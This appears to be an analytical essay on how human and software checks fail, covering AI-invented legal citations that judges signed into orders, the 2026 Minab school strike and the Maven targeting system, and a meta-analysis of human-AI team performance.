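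According to Judge Watkins's opinion in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Georgia Court of Appeals, 2025), the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appear to exist. The trial judge rejected the wife's request in an order that relied on two of them. Lynch seems to have drafted that order. American judges often ask one side, usually the winner, to draft an order for them to sign.

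The wife appealed and pointed out that the two cases were fictitious. Lynch did not address this in her brief. Of the brief's 15 citations, seven were to cases that do not exist and four were to real cases that were irrelevant to the point. Lynch used one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. In June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could. It suspected that AI had written the brief but made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

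| Stage | Who could have checked | What it would have taken | What they may have assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the wife's request | Lynch | Looking up one of seven cases | Her source had supplied real cases |
| Hearing | The wife's side | Looking up one of seven cases | A lawyer would cite only real cases |
| Signing the order | The trial judge | Looking up one of two cases | Lynch had checked, and the wife's side would have objected to a fake |
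| Brief on appeal | Lynch | Reading the wife's brief and looking up the two cases | A signed order must be sound |
| Appeal | The appeal court | Looking up the cases in the order and the brief | Trial courts follow the law unless someone shows otherwise |

Only the appeal court's assumption is on record, as a formal legal presumption. The other assumptions are guesses, but they would explain why nobody looked up any of the cases before the judge signed the order, though each would have taken a minute or two to check in a legal database.

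A reader would not have had to look up every citation. All seven cases in the response were fake, so any one of them would have exposed the problem. In the appeal brief, seven of the 15 citations were to cases that did not exist. The chance that three citations picked at random would all lead to real cases is

8/15 × 7/14 × 6/13 = 12%

Checking three of the 15 citations at random would have found at least one fake 88% of the time. If only one had been fake, the same check would have found it 20% of the time. Spot checks work well when a filing contains many fakes, but they become less reliable as better tools make fakes rarer.

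A legal presumption made the error harder to remove once the judge had signed the order. The husband argued that the appeal court could not review the judge's factual findings because the wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, the appeal court would normally have presumed that the trial court was right. The wife overcame the presumption by showing that the cases cited in the order did not exist. By then, 20 months after her request, she still had no valid ruling on it.

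The Georgia Supreme Court found the same problem in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence, had asked for a new trial. According to Justice Land's opinion in *Payne v. State* (2026), the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order rejecting the request, and did not verify the citations. Leslie told the justices that the order "was revised", and Law & Crime reports that the state's draft was 37 pages long and the signed order 33. At least nine citations in the final version were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point, so whoever revised the draft had evidently not checked its sources.

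The court criticised the district attorney's office as well as Leslie. Two justices objected, arguing that a district attorney "must be able to trust and rely upon her staff". A large office could hardly work without that trust, but it also means that a supervisor's name on a brief is weak evidence that the supervisor checked it.

### Two federal judges withdraw their orders

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors in them. Senator Charles Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether AI had been involved, and both judges replied by letter that October.

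Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, let shareholders go ahead with a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists the errors that the company's lawyer found in his opinion. It said that three earlier lawsuits had survived requests to dismiss them, but judges had dismissed all three. It also contained invented quotations, including two attributed to the company or its chief executive. Neals (2025) explained that a law student interning for him had used ChatGPT for research, against his policy. He said that an early draft was then put on the public record by mistake, before the usual review and citation check.

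Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to Insurance Journal (2025), his order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted the state law and cited a case that does not exist. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. He blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and, like Neals, said that his staff had published an early draft without the normal review.

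If the letters are accurate, nobody carried out the checks in these two cases. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges signed the rulings, so their signatures did not show that they had checked the text. A law professor quoted in a news report copied by the AI Incident Database said the judges' excuses raise the question of whether judges regularly publish drafts.

The CorMedix opinion was public for just over three weeks, and in that time lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit cited it to support their case. After their opponents pointed out some of the errors, the lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. A judge in the second case would have had little reason to doubt the opinion, since it came from a federal court and did not mention ChatGPT.

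The errors were also biased in one direction. Neals's opinion misdescribed three lawsuits, each in a way that seemed to support its conclusion, and Lynch's invented cases all supported her client. When someone asks a language model for cases supporting one side, the most likely continuation is a case that does, whether or not one exists, so invented citations usually favour whoever asked for them. Neals reached the same conclusion in a corrected opinion that August, so the errors may not have changed his result.

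Judge Neals put his ban on AI in legal research and drafting into writing, although the intern had already ignored an oral ban and a similar rule at law school. Judge Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of every case cited. The printouts are the more direct remedy for fake cases, since nobody can print a case that does not exist, but somebody still has to read them to check whether each case supports the claim.

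### Why opponents find what colleagues miss

Opposing lawyers questioned the fake cases in *Mata* and found the errors in the CorMedix opinion. The wife's side raised the problem in Shahid's case, and the state's lawyers asked Wingate to correct his order. An opponent gains from finding a fault, whereas a colleague may want to get the document filed before a deadline. A colleague can also approve a brief without opening any of the cases, but an opponent who wants to argue that a case does not apply has to find and read it first. An opponent should therefore have a much lower conditional miss rate than a colleague in the formula for passed errors.

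Checks within one office can fail even after a warning. Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that cited more fake cases. But the public record makes colleagues look worse at catching fakes than they are, because the fakes they catch before filing never reach the court.

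Opposing lawyers do not always check citations either. In a California dispute over visits to a dog, one side's lawyer cited invented cases and the court ruled for her client. The opposing lawyer, David Beavans, then drafted the order for the judge to sign and repeated the fake citations. His client later appealed because of them. The California Court of Appeal agreed that the lower court had been wrong to rely on fictitious cases, but held that the client had lost the right to complain because his own side had written the order.

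One of the fake cases in that dispute, *Marriage of Twigg*, also appeared in an online article. Techdirt's *A Reddit Post, An AI Hallucination, And Two Lawyers* quotes the appeal court's finding that a later filing gave the case a date and additional references that the article did not have. Nobody explained where these details came from. In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon uses the title phrase for the way fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. Similarly, the mistaken face match in Kimberlee Williams's case looked like a police finding by the time it reached the third county.

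A judge can also rely on a fictitious case after the opposing lawyer has exposed it. In another California case, a mother wanted a restraining order to protect her child from the father. His lawyer's brief cited a fictitious case and misstated the law. Her lawyer pointed this out "directly and swiftly", but the trial judge relied on both errors and refused the order. The California Court of Appeal reversed the decision.

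Checks by opposing lawyers are also biased, because they look for errors that hurt their own clients. Errors that help their clients can survive, and so can errors that hurt people who have no lawyer or cannot afford to have citations checked. Making the offender pay the other side can help cover the cost of checking. The $2,500 penalty in *Shahid* went to the wife, and Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge who barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

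### What Charlotin's database counts

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026. He collects them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. With some exceptions, he includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An error is therefore usually counted only if someone notices it and a court writes about it.

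Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of entries depends on how often people look as well as on how often they make mistakes. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 documents with fake citations, someone notices 20% of them and a court writes about half of those. The database gains

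1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 cases

If people become twice as good at noticing fake citations, the count of detected fakes rises by 200 instead of 100, even though lawyers have made no more mistakes. If the number of fakes also halves, the count still rises by 100, so it doesn't show the drop.

The same uncertainty applies to the recent fall in recorded cases. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, then 117 in the first part of the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall, and does not think hallucinations are a major problem. He may be right about the size of the problem, since the known cases must be a small share of all court filings. But part of the fall could come from delays in finding recent decisions, or from a shift towards errors that are harder to notice.

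An audit that checks every document in a sample would not depend on complaints. Researchers have done a similar check of biomedical papers. Fortune (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The federal courts do not systematically count even the known incidents nationally, according to a letter to Grassley from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025).

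### How often legal research tools are wrong

Researchers at Stanford ran the best-known tests. In the first, three general-purpose language models from 2022 and 2023 hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. In the second, released in 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested research tools made for lawyers. These tools search a legal database and write an answer from what they find, which should help them avoid inventing cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the tools' hallucination rates at 17 to 33%. These rates include answers that cited real cases but described the law wrongly, so they don't measure how often the tools invented citations.

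Both tests are out of date because the models have improved a great deal since. Academic research has a similar problem, and Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, more recently checked 100 references from search tools built for scholars. He concluded that such tools almost never invent a reference, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code instead of the language model. Most of the remaining errors were small mistakes in the details of a reference or real papers cited for claims they do not support.

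Lawyers still get into trouble with specialised legal tools, even though those built in the same way should also produce few fake cases. In April 2026 a federal appeal court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers named a tool, and perhaps 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. We cannot turn these counts into error rates without knowing how many lawyers use each product.

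If fake cases become rare, misused real ones will matter more. A reader can find a fake case by looking up its citation in a database, but has to read a real case to see that it doesn't support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left in the false statements of law. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake citations but kept the claims they had been cited for, which the judge called a cover-up.

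### What courts have tried

Courts have mostly relied on punishment. Among the American cases involving lawyers where the database gives an amount, the median is $3,000 and the largest is about $110,000, though these figures include both fines and legal fees. Some judges have gone further, as when the Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required 12 hours of extra training.

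Publicity and fines did not stop the early growth in invented citations. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the story of *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but far more cases followed. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to repeat the mistake and then did. If a lawyer believes the citations are real, the threat of a fine can do little unless it makes him look them up. Checking also takes time that the tool was supposed to save. A March 2026 paper on service workers, cited by Axios, found that they failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If lawyers are similar, a high chance of being caught may do more than a heavy fine to make them check.

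Other courts have tried rules on disclosure and verification. Under the federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025, judges and staff are to verify everything AI produces and consider disclosing its use. One federal appeal court decided against requiring all lawyers to certify how they had used AI, while another imposed a two-year certification requirement on a single firm after an incident. At least one state now requires filings to include a verification that the authorities cited exist. Verification seems more useful than disclosure alone, since a judge who knows that a lawyer used AI still doesn't know which citations are wrong, and a fake citation is equally harmful whatever its source.

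Software can do much of this checking. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, and Charlotin has built his own checker. A database look-up is largely independent of the language model's error because the citation's plausibility does not affect the result. Neals's and Wingate's staff already had citation-checking software, but the faulty drafts never went through it. A court could avoid this by automatically checking every filing and every order before publication. The software would not catch a real case cited for a point it does not support, and readers might check less carefully for this if the software had confirmed that every case existed.

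Courts and publishers also try to keep published errors from spreading. Neals and Wingate removed their faulty orders from public view so that nobody would cite them. Insurance Journal reports that Wingate refused the state attorney general's request to restore the original, which made it harder for the public to see what had gone wrong. According to UNC Law Library, the legal database Lexis keeps the text of decisions that mention fake cases unchanged and adds a notice that some citations are "unverifiable" and may be invalid.

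In *Payne*, the Georgia Supreme Court sent the case back and ruled that neither side's lawyers could draft the new order. A judge can sign a lawyer's draft without reading the cases it cites, but has to work from the cases to write the order. Many trial judges don't have time to write their own orders, though, and the court did not forbid lawyers from drafting them in general. It only urged judges to review proposed orders carefully, bearing in mind that AI may have helped to write them.

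Known cases fell during 2026 while courts were punishing more lawyers, adopting new rules and getting better software, and while the models were improving. The count alone cannot show how much each change contributed to the fall. A court system could learn more by introducing automatic checks in some courts before others and auditing a random sample of filings from both groups.

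## The 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base, and the US military's target database still listed it as a military site. Opposing lawyers found many of the invented citations because they could read the court filings, but nobody outside a military can read its target list before an attack, so its own staff have to find the mistakes, sometimes in very little time.

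*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation in late November 2026. Public knowledge of the strike comes mostly from satellite images and anonymous officials who spoke to journalists, so some parts of the account are much better established than others.

### The strike and the death toll

After bombs began falling on Tehran that morning, staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Many of the bereaved parents had half an hour or less between the first call and the strike, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war. At least two missiles hit the school.

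Early reports put the death toll at 175 or more. In April, a local Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. These lower figures are more reliable because the prosecutor and Airwars both worked from lists of names, and Airwars looked for independent sources for each name.

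The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base next to the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that President Trump said four months after the attack, "I don't think it was us". He later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike. The evidence of American responsibility is strong, but the government has not formally accepted responsibility.

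### How the school stayed in the target database

Satellite images show that the building had become a school. The New York Times found that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. Just Security points out that the school also had a "years-long online presence".

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. The agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles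 Times investigation, adds that the central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China.

People who knew the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the DIA had given Centcom a label that described the school building as a military target, and that Centcom's officers had used the old data to create the coordinates for the strike. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) gave a similar explanation the same day, though the two reports may share some unnamed sources. It is less clear what the military thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that it had been identified as a factory, while another mentioned an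 arms depot in the same area.

An American official told the Associated Press that an analyst may have identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not reach enough of the agencies involved. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database entry. The analyst's finding is fairly well supported, since several news organisations have reported it, but nobody has published the note itself.

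In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had also bypassed more general warnings, in important databases, that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the platform on which the Pentagon develops targets included these alerts, with instructions to verify old intelligence again. The claim depends on three anonymous sources, and none of the reports describes what a commander saw on the screen.

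### Maven and the approval of targets

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to recognise objects in drone video. By 2026 it also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to search and summarise documents. The Washington Post reports that while the military was planning the attack on Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

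It is uncertain whether Maven suggested the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. But a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Both could be right if Maven took the site from an old list and proposed it again.

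Legal advisers still review each target, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, has to approve it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes another review 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when reviewers can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Nobody has said publicly whether they did so for Minab. It is also unknown whether Centcom used target vetting here, an optional process in American doctrine that checks the intelligence behind a target.

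| Stage | What it received | What it could have checked | What it may have assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Signs that the building had become a school | Whether the note had reached the target database | The people responsible for the entry would see the note |
| Staff who maintained the database | An old entry for a military site | Recent images and other agencies' records | The entry was right unless somebody reported a change |
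| Centcom planners using Maven | The DIA's label and, according to CNN's sources, warnings about old data | Recent images, maps and an internet search | The DIA had updated the entry, or Maven would flag a problem |
| Lawyers and the approving commander | A proposed target with a military label | When somebody had last verified the label | The planners had verified it |
| Crew that fired the missiles | Coordinates | Very little | The target had passed every review |

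Most of the assumptions in the last column are inferred. Journalists have directly reported only one, that some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The others resemble the assumption of the lawyers and judges who each thought an invented citation had already been checked.

### Why repeated reviews may not have helped

In a July 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A reviewer who compares a target with the database entry it came from will find that they agree even if the entry is wrong, so the repeated validations may not have been independent checks.

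Suppose 2% of old entries describe buildings that are no longer military. If ten reviewers in turn compare the target list with the database, they approve everything, and 2% of the approved targets are still wrong. Now suppose one reviewer looks at recent images instead, and approves 99% of the buildings that are still military and 10% of those that are not. The share of approved targets that are wrong falls to

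(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.2%

In the formula for passed errors, the conditional miss rate is 100% for each of the ten reviewers who use the database and 10% for the one who uses new images. The Minab reviewers do not seem to have used recent images. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military's images were seven years old. Images that old should still have shown the school's play area, which The Washington Post found in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The reviewers may have missed it because they expected to see a military building, or they may have relied mainly on the database entry. Albergotti points out that without older images for comparison, a reviewer would have had little reason to notice that the walls and entrances were new.

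The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

### Staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence

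Some Centcom staff expected the Maven software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

If both accounts are accurate, Maven's designers relied on the military to keep the data correct, while some military staff relied on Maven to flag errors, and neither side did the checking that the other expected.

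If staff accepted the entry because Maven raised no warning, that was an omission error, but it differs from a radiologist's. Breast screening software checks for cancer in every examination, so a low score is evidence that a woman does not have cancer, even though the software misses some cancers. If Maven was not checking for outdated entries, the absence of a warning was no evidence that the entry was current. Expecting a warning was still understandable, because a program that combines satellite images with intelligence reports and ranks targets by importance seems likely to detect when an image and a report disagree. If it did not, users could have found out only if somebody had told them or if the screen had listed the checks it had run.

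The report deserves some caution. Erfan's newsletter campaigns against the Trump administration, and its headline puts more blame on AI than the text does, which lists AI as one of several causes. The report also leaves out how many people had this expectation and whether any of them worked on the Minab target.

It is also hard to reconcile with CNN's report that the system did warn about old data. Both could be true if the databases carried a general warning that many entries were old, while staff expected Maven to warn them when a specific entry conflicted with other evidence. The warnings may also have appeared in a program that Maven's users did not have open. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that systems of this kind can flag the age of data and prompt further verification, so a third possibility is that the military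 failed to set up a function it already had.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If the warning did not exist, engineers could add it. If commanders saw it and went ahead anyway, a second warning might not have stopped them, and the military would need a rule that nobody can approve a target until someone has dealt with the original warning.

### A thousand targets in a day

O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Centcom, said in March that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days. Erfan, summarising the Bloomberg investigation, describes the same change less favourably, writing that building and vetting a list of proposed targets used to take staff hours and took minutes with Maven.

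If Maven saves an analyst three hours finding and preparing a target, the analyst could spend those hours checking it. But a commander can instead use the time to attack more targets, and then each one may get less attention than before.

Suppose 50 analysts have 12 hours each to review a list, and 2% of its entries are out of date. With 100 targets they can spend six hours on each, and with 1,000 they can spend 36 minutes. If they miss 10% of the outdated entries when they have six hours and 50% when they have 36 minutes, the number of mistaken targets they approve is

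100 targets: 100 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2

1,000 targets: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 10

Ten times as many targets lead to 50 times as many mistakes, because there are more outdated entries and the reviewers find a smaller share of them. Even if the reviewers found the same share as before, there would be ten times as many mistakes. A military that judges its targeting software by the error rate per strike will not notice the increase that comes from the number of targets alone.

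The actual first-day list took more than a day to compile. The Israeli military has said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites to strike. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks of planning, and three people who knew the vetting process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the speed and scale of the campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate.

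The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. In 2022 Congress had directed the Pentagon to create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Hegseth later shrank sharply. Across the department, the number of such staff fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20, according to Erfan's summary. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

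One task that stopped was updating the no-strike lists, which record protected places such as schools and hospitals. These lists could have been a fairly independent check, because their compilers start by looking for civilian buildings instead of confirming military ones. A school on the no-strike list would have clearly contradicted a naval building at the same coordinates on the target list. But Wes Bryant, who used to work at the centre, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he was there. The cuts removed people who might have added the school, but it is uncertain whether they would have done so in time.

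### Human error or reliance on AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error was more likely. Albergotti heard the same from former military officials. He argued that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision.

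The September reports described a larger role for AI in the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that too much reliance on AI had contributed to it, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. An earlier analysis, summarised in Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, blamed the combination of old data and a fast targeting system, not a language model.

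Most of these claims are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database, and nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Staff may still have checked less carefully because they were using Maven. Petraeus is probably right about the final decision, but a human decision is a weak safeguard if the person making it has only the wrong label to go on.

The September account should probably count for more than the first explanations, because it came from people with access to a nearly finished investigation, while the officials in March spoke less than three weeks after the strike. But the people involved have reasons to favour one version, since commanders look better if the software failed them and Palantir looks better if the data was at fault. Junior staff have the least opportunity to give their side in public, and blame can easily fall on the person nearest to the failure,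 as in the Tempe crash.

The Minab error was in a database entry, so Maven could have passed it on even if it recognised every object in images perfectly, if nobody used it to check that entry against new images. Critics of Maven sometimes cite its accuracy at recognising objects. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeats, show that it identified objects in images correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old.

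### Whether slower work would have caught the error

Treating the people, databases and software as one system explains how the error could survive even though one analyst had found it and Maven may have worked as its makers intended. An investigation that looked only for a faulty part might stop at the outdated entry. Correcting that entry would not fix the unconnected tool where the analyst's note was lost, or settle who should check the age of the data.

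This account cannot show that a slower, more human process would have saved the school. Several reviews left the entry unchanged during the about seven years between the analyst's note and the strike. The embassy bombing shows that planners without Maven can trust an old record too. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation.

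There is also evidence that haste mattered. CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings to save time, and that this decision directly contributed to the strike. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The analyst in 2019 recognised the change, so a person with the right images could detect it.

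More time would probably have helped if reviewers had used it to check recent images or public sources, but rereading the same entry more carefully would hardly have helped. The Pentagon could test this by giving analysts a set of old targets, some of which it knows have changed use, and varying the time they have and the sources they can see. It could also count how many outdated entries reviewers removed from the first-day list. If they removed 50 and missed one, Minab was a rare failure of a fairly good check, but if they removed none, the list may hardly have been checked.

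A systems account also does not settle who is responsible. Commanders who knowingly set aside a warning made a choice, even if the database should have been better. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Asser Institute argues that failing to ensure the data was recent would itself violate the legal duty to take feasible precautions in an attack. EconoTimes reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

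The military may also have been slow to learn from the strike. After a notable attack, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it to do so for Minab. Centcom allowed only a few officers to see what investigators had learned in interviews, though commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information. An American official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the DIA's review, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead together. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the greatest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision.

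### Changes to Maven and to targeting procedure

*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), which also relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom now uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

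These changes add the check that some staff had wrongly thought was already there. Palantir was careful not to accept responsibility, but the new functions suggest that such a check was technically possible. Lewis told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

How much the new flags help will depend on how often they appear. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have old entries and six of those are wrong. A warning on every old entry would cover all six errors, but 99% of the warnings would be about buildings that are still military, and a commander in a hurry might start ignoring them. Early computer-aided detection in mammography had the same problem with false marks. If Maven warned only when an image or a public listing contradicted the entry, it might flag just 20 targets, including five of the six errors, and reviewers could investigate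 every flag properly.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and a planner removes the target from one list, the old entry may stay in the database and appear on the next list unless somebody corrects it there too. The analyst's discovery in 2019 was lost in much the same way. Staff may also now treat a target without a flag as cleared, and look less carefully for problems that Maven is not designed to find. The published accounts of the changes do not include a miss rate for Maven or for the people who use it.

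### A false cargo report and early strikes in Somalia

In September 2026, CNN reported on another military error, in which an AI-assisted report contained a false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo. Aircraft were already in the air by the time somebody caught the mistake. In Minab, by contrast, the false information was in an old database, and the dispute is over whether AI should have caught it.

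A check that works this late is better than none, but it gives little reason to trust the earlier ones. The crews could still turn back, but a few minutes later the error might have been irreversible. Two known cases also can't show how often late checks succeed, because a mistaken strike on a school leaves evidence that outsiders can find, while an error that staff catch in time usually stays secret unless someone tells a journalist.

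A study of many strikes would be more informative than either case. *Maven's dawn*, which Shabibi (2026) wrote for Airwars, examined the early use of Maven's image recognition in Somalia. The American military introduced it at a base there in December 2017, after training it on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased afterwards, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it.

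This counts against the claim that better image analysis alone will protect civilians. But it does not establish that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used its algorithms remains classified. Without knowing which strikes used them, researchers can compare the periods before and after Maven arrived, but not strikes with and without it. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven's introduction, which could have increased civilian harm regardless of the software. The early algorithms did a narrower job than the 2026 system, which helps to choose and rank targets.

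Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria in which a correct detection led to a disputed attack. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. People still had to judge whether the men in the vehicle were a threat. If Barakat's account is true, even a perfect detector would not have prevented the mistake, and the men would have been spared if the vehicle had gone unnoticed.

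## When a human–machine pair beats its better member

The seven cases cannot show how common failure is, because many other human–machine pairs may be working well without making the news. Experiments are a better guide, and the most useful ones measure how well people alone, the machine alone and the two together do the same task.

### Pooled experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) averaged the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they went through. Each experiment had to report the performance of people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. This ruled out the many studies that cannot detect complementarity because they never test the AI alone. The Swedish screening trial MASAI,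 for example, compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not, but had no group in which AI read the images alone.

The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

A small correction for sample size is left out here.

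| What the pair is compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
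| The better of the two, when AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If the scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of ten points, the average human–AI pair would score about six points more than people alone and two points less than the better of the person and the AI working alone. AI usually helped people, but an organisation that cared only about the average score would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

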